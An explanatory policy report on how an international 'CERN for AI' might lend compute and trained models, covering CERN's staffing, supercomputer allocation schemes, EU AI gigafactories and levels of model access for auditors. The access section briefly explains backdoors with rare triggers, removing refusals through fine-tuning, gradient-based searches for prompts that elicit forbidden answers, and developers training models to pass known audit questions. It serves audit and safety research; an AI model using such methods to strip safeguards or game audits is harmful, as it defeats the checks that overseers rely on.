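# User-facility and in-house designs for an international AI institution

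## The two designs, and what CERN is

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva. It dates from 1954, has 25 member states, and builds accelerators, which push protons and other particles to very high energies so that physicists can study what comes out when the particles hit each other or a solid target. A "CERN for AI" would be a roughly similar institution, in which several governments pool money and people for research on advanced AI systems.

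Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes proponents of a "CERN for AI" as hoping for safer AI and closer international coordination. But the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label to mean at least four different things, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some want a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories. Others want an international institute that tests AI models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, or a joint project to build the most advanced models.

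A simpler disagreement about who does the research underlies these aims. In a **user-facility design**, the institution owns and runs expensive equipment and lends it to researchers employed elsewhere. The institution's employees, called host staff, maintain the equipment and help visitors use it. Visiting researchers are called users, and the university, institute or company that employs them is their home institution. Large telescopes work this way. In an **in-house design**, the institution hires the researchers, sets their agenda and builds its own AI systems.

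For AI the expensive equipment is mostly compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. It consists of many thousands of specialised chips in one place, connected fast enough to work together on a single calculation. A modern AI model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start of training, the weights produce nonsense. The chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, calculate how to change each weight so that the model would have done slightly better, make those changes, and repeat with the next batch. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run and alter the model using far less compute than the training took.

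Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the largest run up to the time of writing. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about three thousand years to complete that run. A hundred thousand of them would take about twelve days without interruptions, though real runs always have some. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, writers on regulation often use FLOP as a proxy. The same paper counts a run as "frontier" if it is larger than any before it and might threaten national or international security.

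### CERN's staff and its users

People who cite CERN as a precedent usually picture a small host staff and a large visiting community, which is partly accurate. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff on the laboratory's own budget, 1,235 fellows and graduates (people early in their careers, on fixed terms), and 12,639 users, about five per staff post.

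CERN's ratio of five users to each staff post does not mean five hours of visitors' work for each hour of staff work. CERN's *Our People* explains that the laboratory counts staff in full-time equivalents and users by head, and that visits range from a seminar to several years. The staff is also small only relative to the number of users. With the fellows and graduates, the laboratory has some 3,800 people of its own, which makes it a large research organisation. An AI institution that copied the five-to-one ratio and started with 500 users would have 100 staff, too few to run anything like CERN.

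Many more of CERN's 2,575 staff work on its main accelerators than on its four big experiments. In 2025 the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the laboratory's biggest accelerator, took up 294 staff posts, and the two older accelerator complexes that feed it, the PS and the SPS, took up 204 and 130. These 628 posts don't include the teams that support or upgrade the machines. The four big experiments at the LHC (ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb), each built around a detector that records the particles coming out of the collisions, had about 180 CERN posts between them.

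The CMS experiment had 45 CERN posts and 1,225 doctoral students in 2025, and submitted 84 papers. CERN hosted only 258 doctoral students of its own that year across the whole laboratory, so the great majority of those at CMS must belong to outside universities. A consortium of such universities and institutes runs the experiment. Its members pool money and people to build one detector, then analyse the data together.

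The usual summary is roughly right that CERN's employees build and run the accelerators, while outside institutes build the detectors and do the physics. But CERN staff also help to prepare and operate the experiments and to analyse the data. At LHCb, for example, CERN has full responsibility for the online system and for technical coordination. Another 108 posts went into upgrades of the LHC detectors in 2025, so the figure of 180 understates CERN's share of the experimental work. Some of the accelerator work also happens outside CERN. National laboratories such as CEA in France and INFN in Italy do research on stronger magnets for future colliders.

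Two parts of CERN come close to being pure examples of the user-facility and in-house designs. ISOLDE, which produces beams of radioactive isotopes, is a user facility in the ordinary sense and served 50 experiments in 2025. The theory department is closer to the in-house design because it employs physicists to do physics. It had only 22 staff posts, yet CERN theorists and their co-authors put out 269 preprints in 2025. Even there, visitors outnumber residents, with 775 paid short-term guests over the year.

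Users of the large LHC experiments supply the detectors and raise much of the money for them, whereas users of a telescope or an ordinary computing centre submit a proposal and receive data. Each detector takes many institutes years to build.

### SHiP: one experiment, two builders

SHiP, the Search for Hidden Particles, is still under construction, but it shows the division of labour better than the finished experiments do. It will fire protons from the SPS into a thick tungsten target. Physicists hope that a few collisions will produce particles that interact so weakly that every earlier detector missed them. Nearly everything else that comes out of the target would interfere with the search, especially muons (particles similar to electrons but heavier), which magnets have to sweep aside before they reach the instruments downstream.

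CERN considered several proposals for experiments of this type and chose SHiP in 2024. None of its experimental halls could take the SPS's full beam power, so choosing SHiP committed CERN to building the Beam Dump Facility in an existing underground hall. This requires removing the experiment now in the hall, designing a target that can absorb a 2.6-megajoule pulse every 7.2 seconds, and putting up a service building with a remotely operated crane. CERN's engineers have already dug up 618 tonnes of cast-iron shielding from a disused neutrino facility to reuse.

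CERN also decides how to divide the protons among experiments. Under the plan, SHiP gets 4 × 10¹⁹ protons a year and the other experiments in the same area get about 1.25 × 10¹⁹. That is within the range those programmes have used annually since 2013, so SHiP draws on spare capacity and the others lose little or nothing.

The collaboration is responsible for the detector. According to CERN, it has 42 member institutes from 18 countries. The institutes have to find their own funding. *SHiP experiment at the SPS Beam Dump Facility* (SHiP Collaboration and CERN's HI-ECN3 Project Team, April 2025) describes applications to national agencies that institutes in Italy, Switzerland and the UK had submitted or were preparing. The member institutes also divide the work on the apparatus. Institutes in Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the UK work on the magnetic muon shield. German, Italian and Swiss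 institutes work with CERN on the large vessel in which hidden particles might decay and on the instruments that would track the decay products.

CERN's accounts for 2025 show the same split in miniature. The laboratory spent 4.9 million Swiss francs and 4.7 staff posts on the beam facility, against 0.5 million francs and a single post on SHiP itself. (These are small sums because both projects were still mostly on paper.)

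The boundary is less clear in the hardware. The muon shield belongs to the experiment, but its first section is a magnetised block inside the target complex, which belongs to the facility. Neither side could design its part alone, and the collaboration had to give CERN a list of requirements before the engineers could finish their plans. The schedules also depend on each other. According to CERN's report, SHiP is due to start recording physics data in 2032. In a June 2026 conference paper, *The SHiP/NA67 experiment at the ECN3 high-intensity beam facility*, Climescu expected the first beam by 2033 and the detector's technical design reports within about two years. The beam and the detector are useless without each other, but no single manager employs all the people who have to finish on time.

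### Which part of AI is the accelerator?

CERN produces particle beams, and outside scientists use them for experiments. Anyone copying this model for AI has to decide what to provide in place of the beams, and there are two candidates.

Suppose the computing cluster is the equivalent of CERN's accelerator. Host staff then buy the chips, keep them powered and cool, and write the software that allocates them among users. Outside teams bring data and code. The training run is their experiment, and the weights are their product. The host needs excellent data-centre engineers but nobody who knows how to build a frontier model. A frontier run can occupy a very large cluster for weeks, so only a few teams could ever have one. Smaller groups would have to work together on one model, as SHiP's 42 institutes have done on one detector. It is unclear whether AI research groups would accept that. Most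 of the machine would probably go to many smaller projects.

The frontier model could also be the counterpart of CERN's accelerator. To offer outsiders its own model, as CERN offers them its beam, an institution must first train one. This is the in-house design, in which the institution hires researchers who can build frontier systems and gives them first call on the compute. That priority is a source of friction once visitors want the same compute. Outsiders work on the model after it is trained, testing what it can do, looking for the conditions under which it fails, and studying how it works inside. Their experiments start with a trained model, which would have been their main result if they had been lent a cluster.

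CERN is a precedent for both designs. Outsiders do the physics there, and some people argue from this that an AI institution should leave model building to outsiders too. Others argue that the institution's own employees should build the models, since CERN's employees build its accelerators, including the largest machine in their field. The disagreement is mainly about whether training a frontier model is more like building the LHC or running ATLAS. CERN's history cannot settle this, because the machine and the experiment are separate in particle physics, while a trained model is a bit of both.

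The proposals divide accordingly. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants a development effort that would build the technology securely and in the global interest. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has proposed that the EU develop its own trustworthy models, with a single hub for the researchers and one to five separate hubs for the compute. The Chatham House analysis raises the possibility that the institution could instead broker access to cutting-edge systems so that researchers can compare their safety, biases and robustness. A broker can lend models it did not make, which has no close equivalent at CERN because CERN produces its own beams.

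The analogy also fails in one respect on either reading. Protons are used up when they hit SHiP's target, so physicists have to return to CERN for more, whereas a model's weights can be reused and copied exactly. "Lending" a model can therefore mean several things. The host might let users send the model questions and read the answers, let them inspect and modify its internals on the host's own machines, or give them the weights. The last is hardly a loan, because the host cannot prevent users from keeping a copy.

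Together these choices leave four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who trains the frontier models | What outside researchers get | Nearest thing at CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lent | Users, if anyone at the institution does | Machine time | Beam time at ISOLDE |
| Compute and models lent | Companies or other outside developers | Machine time, and access to models that already exist | None |
| Models built in-house and opened to outsiders | Host staff | Access to the institution's own models | The LHC and its experiments |
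| Models built in-house and kept closed | Host staff | Whatever findings the institution publishes | None |

Lending compute, with or without models, is a user-facility design. Building models and keeping them closed is the pure in-house design. An institution that builds models and then opens them employs its own staff to build them, like an in-house laboratory, and hosts outside researchers, like a user facility. This arrangement is the closest to CERN, but its classification also depends most on detail. An institution could let outsiders query its models but withhold the weights, or open last year's model but keep this year's closed. In either case, it could be unclear which of the two bottom rows describes the institution.

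## How a shared facility lends computing time

Public supercomputer centres have lent machine time to outside researchers for many years, so the user-facility design can follow an established routine. A team applies, experts review the application, and the centre grants an allocation, which is a set amount of machine time that the team must use by a fixed date. Three current systems cover most of the variation in this routine: the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme, the access calls of the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC, and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR).

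### From proposal to report

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards time on two supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. According to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026), up to 60% of the time on these machines goes to INCITE and 30% goes to a sister programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge. The directors of the two computing centres allocate the remaining 10% at their discretion.

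A newcomer starts with the directors' 10%. An INCITE proposal has to include measurements of how well the team's code runs across many nodes, the servers that make up the machine. Each node on Frontier holds four GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. These measurements require machine time, so the centres give out small start-up accounts year-round and advise teams to apply for one at least two months before the main call closes.

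In a proposal narrative of up to 15 pages, applicants describe the scientific problem, explain why no smaller computer would do, and list milestones with the node-hours each will take. INCITE doesn't send a proposal to reviewers if the milestone table is missing. New proposals for machine time in 2027 were due on 15 June 2026.

Panels of outside scientists then judge the merit of the research, while staff at the computing centres check whether the team can use the machine efficiently. A committee of centre directors and programme managers chooses the projects after both reviews. Scientific impact counts most, and the technical check mainly screens out teams that aren't ready. AI projects go through the same process and compete for the same hours as simulations of supernovae or turbulent flow, though an extra panel of data and AI specialists sometimes reviews them too.

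For 2026, 109 reviewers read 142 proposals, and INCITE awarded computing time to 75 projects. The reviewers rated 88% of the proposals, about 125, as meritorious, so about 50 meritorious proposals received no time. Applicants requested about 2.2 times the hours available on Frontier and 1.8 times those on Aurora. The average award on Frontier was 827,000 node-hours and the median was 700,000. INCITE expects awards for 2027 to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, and applicants who want more have to discuss it with the management beforehand. INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their PhD who have never led an INCITE project.

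Winners hear in November and can start on 1 February, seven and a half months after the deadline. Every institution on the team must sign a user agreement before the project starts, so a slow legal department can delay its researchers. The centre assigns each project a scientist who knows both the field and the machine. During the project, the leader reports every quarter on milestones and publications, and teams with two- or three-year awards must apply for renewal each year.

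Companies can apply too. Those that want to keep their results private go through the same review and pay the full cost of the machine time. The centres ban some material from their machines, including classified information and anything on the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

### Faster routes for smaller projects

EuroHPC (formally the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC JU) is an EU body in Luxembourg with 38 participating states. It controls a share of the time on the supercomputers it co-finances. Up to 30% of that share goes to companies' AI projects, according to slides published by the ADR Association (2025), a European AI and robotics group. EuroHPC has designed its AI access around waits shorter than seven and a half months, which is a long time in AI.

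EuroHPC JU offers small companies three routes to computing time, depending on how much they need. On the smallest route, Playground, it checks only eligibility and technical fit, takes applicants in the order they apply, and decides within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* lists a four-working-day approval time for the middle route. The Large Scale route has a full evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month. Winners of one EU start-up competition skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. All three routes are free for small AI companies.

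Scientists apply through a separate route with technical and peer review. EuroHPC JU (2025) promises access within a month of each cut-off date, and the dates fall roughly every two months, so a team that just misses one could wait three months. Awards follow the order in which applications arrive, which matters because EuroHPC warns that the part of a machine an applicant wants may be unavailable when demand is high. Users pay nothing, but according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* they must include an acknowledgement in their publications, help with publicity events, and submit a report at the end.

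The UK's AIRR includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, awards hours on it but no money, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes, which differ mainly in the size of the award. Companies get their hours under the UK's subsidy-control law. The only published waiting time comes from an unofficial listing, FindMyMoney.App's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR Supercomputers*, which lists weekly reviews and a maximum wait of two weeks for the route aimed at small firms.

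| Route | Main users | Size of one award | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (US) | Any field, any country | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 1 to 3 years |
| EuroHPC Playground | Small firms, beginners | Small | 1 to 3 months |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small firms with experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 1 year |
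| EuroHPC AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies | Varies by machine | 6 months |
| AIRR Gateway (UK) | Researchers, first-time users | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| AIRR Rapid Access (UK) | Small and medium firms | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| AIRR AI Open Access (UK) | Projects in priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months |

A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. One node-hour on Frontier is four GPU-hours, so INCITE's usual range there is 2 to 8 million GPU-hours.

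### How large a model an allocation could train

Hours alone don't tell you what model a team could train, because chips differ in speed. The conversion to FLOP is short:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × FLOP per second × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. "FLOP per second" is the chip's peak speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a real run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and 35% is a reasonable assumption for a large run.

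A GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a million hours if it runs at 35% of its peak (10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35). Epoch AI, an outside research institute that tracks AI development, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025. The Grok 4 estimate is five times the 10²⁶ quoted earlier as the largest run. A million GPU-hours would therefore supply about a sixteenth of the computation used for GPT-4 and one four-hundredth of that used for Grok 4.

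Comparing real awards requires adjusting for chip speed. Frontier's GPU, the AMD MI250X, peaks at about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, well under half the H100's peak. The average INCITE award of 827,000 node-hours is 3.3 million GPU-hours, but it yields only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The UK's and EuroHPC's largest awards run on chips about as fast as the H100. The EuroHPC figure below is the most that one project can request on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, according to a copy of the Large Scale rules on Granted AI, a site that collects funding calls.

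| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP at 35% utilisation | GPT-4 is larger by | Grok 4 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 16 times | 400 times |
| Average INCITE award, Frontier | 3.3 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 13 times | 310 times |
| Largest AIRR Open Access award | 1.4 million | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 11 times | 280 times |
| Largest EuroHPC request, MareNostrum 5 | 4.6 million | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 times | 85 times |

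The utilisation figure is the least certain number here, but it makes little difference, since even 100% utilisation would multiply every FLOP figure by less than three. The allocations can still support substantial work. Training GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate, and an average INCITE award would cover that five times over. Outside teams do train complete models on public machines. Much AI research, including a lot of safety research, only tests or adapts models that somebody else has trained, which takes far less computing time.

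### Splitting, queues and deadlines

Splitting the time among many teams explains part of the gap. INCITE gave 50 projects a combined 37 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026. Even if all the teams had pooled their time to train one model, they would have had about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for three runs the size of GPT-4's but only a seventh of Grok 4's. The machines are also too small for the largest runs. With every chip on one job, Isambard-AI would need about four months to match GPT-4 and over eight years to match Grok 4.

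INCITE allows joint bids. Berrill and colleagues encourage "community proposals", in which a field agrees on one approach to a big problem, and discourage "umbrella proposals", which bundle loosely related projects to get more hours. A single large training run by many institutes would count as a community proposal. The institutes would then have to agree on the data, the design of the model and who makes urgent decisions when the run crashes, which is harder than agreeing on a list of simulations.

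A cut in the award also hurts a training run more than most other work. When a machine is oversubscribed, the INCITE committee may grant a team fewer hours than it asked for, and uses the milestones to decide what to keep. With two thirds of the hours, a team that planned twelve simulations can run eight and publish the results, but a team that planned one large model has to train a smaller one. The smaller model may not be worth training if the team wanted to study abilities that appear only in the larger one.

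The queue causes a different problem. An INCITE team writes its plan by June for a run that starts in February, and promises milestones for the year after that. This suits climate modellers, whose codes change slowly, but an AI team may find that a better training method or open model came out in the meantime. The shorter European routes largely avoid this by keeping awards small or evaluation light, but a four-day check is not enough to justify awarding a whole supercomputer for several months.

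On MareNostrum 5, a project can use at most 339,000 GPU-hours a month, equivalent to about 460 GPUs running continuously. At that rate, the maximum request of 4,644,864 GPU-hours would take nearly 14 months, but projects may last only 12. (The example in EuroHPC's call gives 12 months for the same figures, so one of them is probably out of date.) A training run of GPT-4's size would take almost four years on 460 GPUs, far longer than a project may last.

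Centres set deadlines because unused hours cannot be recovered. INCITE's sister programme takes back a percentage of each project's unused hours on fixed dates, 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027 in the current round, and gives them to other projects, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). This rule works against AI teams because they often spend months on small experiments before they commit to a big run, so their use is low early and very high late. A facility that lends time for large-scale training would need to reserve blocks of the machine in advance, as observatories do with telescope nights, rather than give each project a monthly ration.

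The UK's Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, used a sensible compromise. Applicants were expected to have already used a small Gateway award, and if they hadn't, UKRI treated their first month as a trial. It released the full award only when the team had shown that its project worked and could scale. An international facility could do the same with a very large run, though it would have some idle time when a trial failed.

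### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The EU is trying to fix the size problem with bigger machines, in two tiers. AI factories are supercomputers equipped for AI, with support staff who help companies and researchers use them. There are 19 in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that some are in operation and others are still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. The press sometimes treats all 19 as running.

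Gigafactories are the larger tier, and none exists yet. The EU wants up to seven. Four medium-sized ones would start with at least 25,000 GPUs as fast as an H100 and grow to 75,000, and three large ones would start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. If one team had all of a large gigafactory at full size, it could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about five and a half months, or GPT-4 in under a week. At the gigafactory's starting size, the Grok 4 run would take more than a year.

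Private consortia are to build and run the gigafactories, and the public won't own them. No single team is likely to get all of a gigafactory's computing time. The EU and national governments will buy time under contracts that last six and a half years, and can pass it on to users. This makes the gigafactories user facilities in the sense of section one, except that the public bodies lending the time are themselves customers.

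Reported costs for the EU's AI gigafactories range from €1 billion to €30 billion. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described €10 billion as EU funding, whereas the EU's own Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) describes the same €10 billion as EU and national money combined, with another €20 billion expected from private investors. EuroHPC's preliminary slides from June break down the public part.

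| Source of money | Four medium sites | Three large sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | 4 × €100 million | 3 × €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU, second phase | 4 × €400 million | 3 × €800 million | €4 billion |
| Member states, matching the EU | 4 × €500 million | 3 × €1 billion | €5 billion |
| Private investors (expected) | | | €20 billion |
| Headline figure | | | €30 billion |

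Only the funding in the first row is secure. The second row depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which politicians have yet to settle, and national governments will match only what the EU pays. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, also puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion. That is a fifth of the EU's share and about a thirtieth of the headline figure.

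The payment schedule makes this worse for investors. Public payments begin only after a gigafactory passes its acceptance tests, up to 18 months after the contract, and then come quarterly for time already delivered. The consortium therefore has to raise the construction money on the basis of future sales. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public role as guaranteed demand, which is accurate but incomplete, because most of the guaranteed money doesn't exist yet.

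In November 2026 the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg relayed findings from the news portal Reporter, which had spoken to three participants in the application process. The participants worried most about demand, saying that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, since they estimated demand at about 30% training and 70% running. They complained that the public share, advertised as 34% of the cost, covers only the AI chips and not buildings, networks, staff or electricity.

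Three unnamed bidders are weak evidence for a claim about a whole market, and bidders gain if the Commission softens its terms. But other evidence supports their account of the funding. EuroHPC limits public money to a third of the spending on computing equipment, according to its own slides, and the secure EU sum matches too. The claim about demand is harder to check but plausible, since few companies have the people to train a large model and most can adapt an existing one.

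Europe's gigafactories could have too few customers for their computing time, even though INCITE turns away good proposals and EuroHPC warns of full machines. INCITE and EuroHPC give most of their users time for free, and many of those users are scientists with no budget to rent it. The gigafactories must sell most of theirs at a price that repays investors. An international AI institution would almost certainly have a queue if it lent its compute for free, but if it depended on rental income, it could end up with idle chips or with tenants who use them to run chatbots.

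EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Companies rarely submit a bid worth billions three weeks early, so the lack of bids by then is weak evidence of low interest. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. The official reason, given in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), is that member states need time to finish their national budget procedures and commit their money.

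Virkkunen, answering for the Commission at the Lisbon briefing on 9 November, called the delay "very regrettable" and said that member states had asked for it so that they could arrange financing and contracts (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). She hoped that projects could start within a year. If that means contracts by late 2027, and set-up takes the full 18 months, the first gigafactory would open around the middle of 2029.

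As evidence of interest, she said that the Commission had expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals for 60 locations. Those proposals came from groups that wanted to build gigafactories, often with government backing, so they are weak evidence of how many companies would rent time in one. The bidders had complained about the renters, whereas her reported remarks concern money and scheduling. EuroHPC's slides do include a partial remedy. A consortium may sign up an "anchor customer", such as a big international cloud company, which would keep control over the capacity it rents. This could fill the machines, but with the same foreign companies that the gigafactories are supposed to make Europe less dependent on.

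## How a facility lends models, and where it gets them

A user facility can lend trained models as well as machine time. How much a team can learn from a model depends on what the host lets the team do with it.

### Five levels of access

**Queries** are the lowest level of access. A user sends the model a prompt and reads the reply, usually through an API, an interface that lets a program send thousands of prompts automatically. Some hosts also show the probability the model gave each possible next word. Queries are enough to measure how a model performs on a fixed set of tasks, such as chemistry exam questions. They can't rule out a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a rare trigger, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten fragments.

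With **fine-tuning through an interface**, a user uploads examples and the host trains a copy of the model a little further on them. The user can then query the altered copy but can't see its weights. This helps to uncover abilities that don't normally appear in a model's replies. For example, a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it, and some extra training on examples of compliance can remove the refusals. But the user can't see which part of the model produced the refusals, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether the training uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

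**Internal access** lets a user read and change a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while turning a prompt into a reply. Unlike the weights, activations change with each prompt. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its behaviour, needs this level of access. A researcher records the activations, overwrites some of them, and checks whether the reply changes. Internal access doesn't help a hospital that wants to test the model on patient records it isn't allowed to send elsewhere, because the model still runs on the host's machines.

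**A copy of the weights** solves the hospital's problem. The user can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, and other groups can repeat the experiment after the host has closed. But each copy is one more that could be stolen. The weights also contain no readable record of the training text, so users can't tell from a copy alone why the model learned a particular fault.

Researchers can use **checkpoints**, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals during training, to find when an ability appeared. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of DeepMind's study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. With the **training data**, researchers can also check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. To find out what the model would have become on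 different data, they would need another training run.

These levels aren't strictly a ladder, because a developer could publish its training data and still offer nothing but queries to the model.

### What auditors need

The level of access matters most for audits, in which outsiders check whether a system meets some standard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access is not enough. It points out that there are too many possible prompts to try and that auditors can't test the parts of a system separately. Many commercial chatbots have filters that block some prompts and replies. An auditor who can only send queries can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or the filter, which matters if someone later runs the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to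 pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Deeper access gives auditors better ways to attack the model. An auditor with internal access can apply the calculation that adjusts the weights in training to the prompt instead, to find which changes in wording push the model towards a forbidden answer. Auditors who can only send queries have to search by trial and error or borrow attacks that worked on other models.

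*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) mostly answers a different question from Casper and colleagues. It treats query access as the minimum that an audit needs, and praises it because auditors can repeat queries easily and see how the system would behave in practice. This is a good argument when auditors want to know whether a hiring tool gives women lower scores, since thousands of paired applications would settle that better than any study of activations. It is weaker when they want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has prompted yet. Casper and colleagues have the better case there, although internal access can't prove that such an ability is absent either. Some of them also stand to gain from deeper access, since they include employees of the testing organisation Apollo Research.

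For a facility, the most useful idea in Casper and colleagues' paper is "de facto white-box" access, which lets users run any process on a model indirectly but not copy its weights. In the paper's table of audit techniques, this allows everything that full access allows except copying the model. So a host could in principle support nearly all the research on a closed model without giving the model away.

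To work out what such a service should offer, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They looked for the least access that each kind of work requires. Queries were enough for many tests of what models could do, often after some fine-tuning, but interpretability research needed the ability to read and change the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the most capable models, and they couldn't get sufficient access to one. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, and families of related models in different sizes. It should also keep old versions available, because researchers can't finish or repeat an experiment on a model that the company has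 replaced.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, has studied the risks of giving evaluation companies and independent researchers access to closed frontier models, before and after release. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, warns of a growing gap between the models that company employees can use and those that outside safety researchers can use. Its main concern is the use of models as research assistants. If AI systems come to do much of the work in safety research, outsiders with weaker systems will get less done.

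### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the closest thing so far to a user facility for access to models' internals. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The service runs on the Delta machine at NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois.

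In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe how a researcher writes an experiment in the programming language Python, using a free software library called NNsight. In one of their examples, the researcher gives a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the". About halfway through the model's calculation, the experiment sets three activations to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" rather than "truth".

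NNsight turns the researcher's instructions into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already running, split across many GPUs. Each part of the system receives the whole list and applies it to its own slice of the model. NDIF then returns the values the researcher asked to save.

Loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. On an ordinary supercomputer, each team that wanted to study the model would reserve enough GPUs for its own copy. NDIF saves GPUs by letting many teams run their experiments on one copy, and an experiment may last a fraction of a second.

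NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises models including the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. Users can also ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists DeepSeek-R1 models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation or collaborator. Researchers elsewhere can run NNsight on their own hardware, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart to NDIF.

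NDIF hosts open models, so it doesn't have to keep their weights secret. A user who can request any value inside a model could copy its weights a slice at a time, which does no harm if the model is open. A facility that gave the same access to a closed model would have to check the data users take out, and those checks would probably block some legitimate experiments.

There is decent evidence that open weights alone weren't enough for many researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, although much stronger open models existed by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that hardware and engineering were partly to blame, but they have an interest in that explanation because they were introducing a service to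 fix both. Some researchers surely chose small models because they are easier to understand. But running a very large model across several machines is hard, and few university groups have the machines.

### Argonne's inference service

Argonne National Laboratory, which runs the Aurora supercomputer, lends models as tools for science. In 2025, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) deployed a service for inference, which means running a trained model. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) announced the service to a wider public in May 2026.

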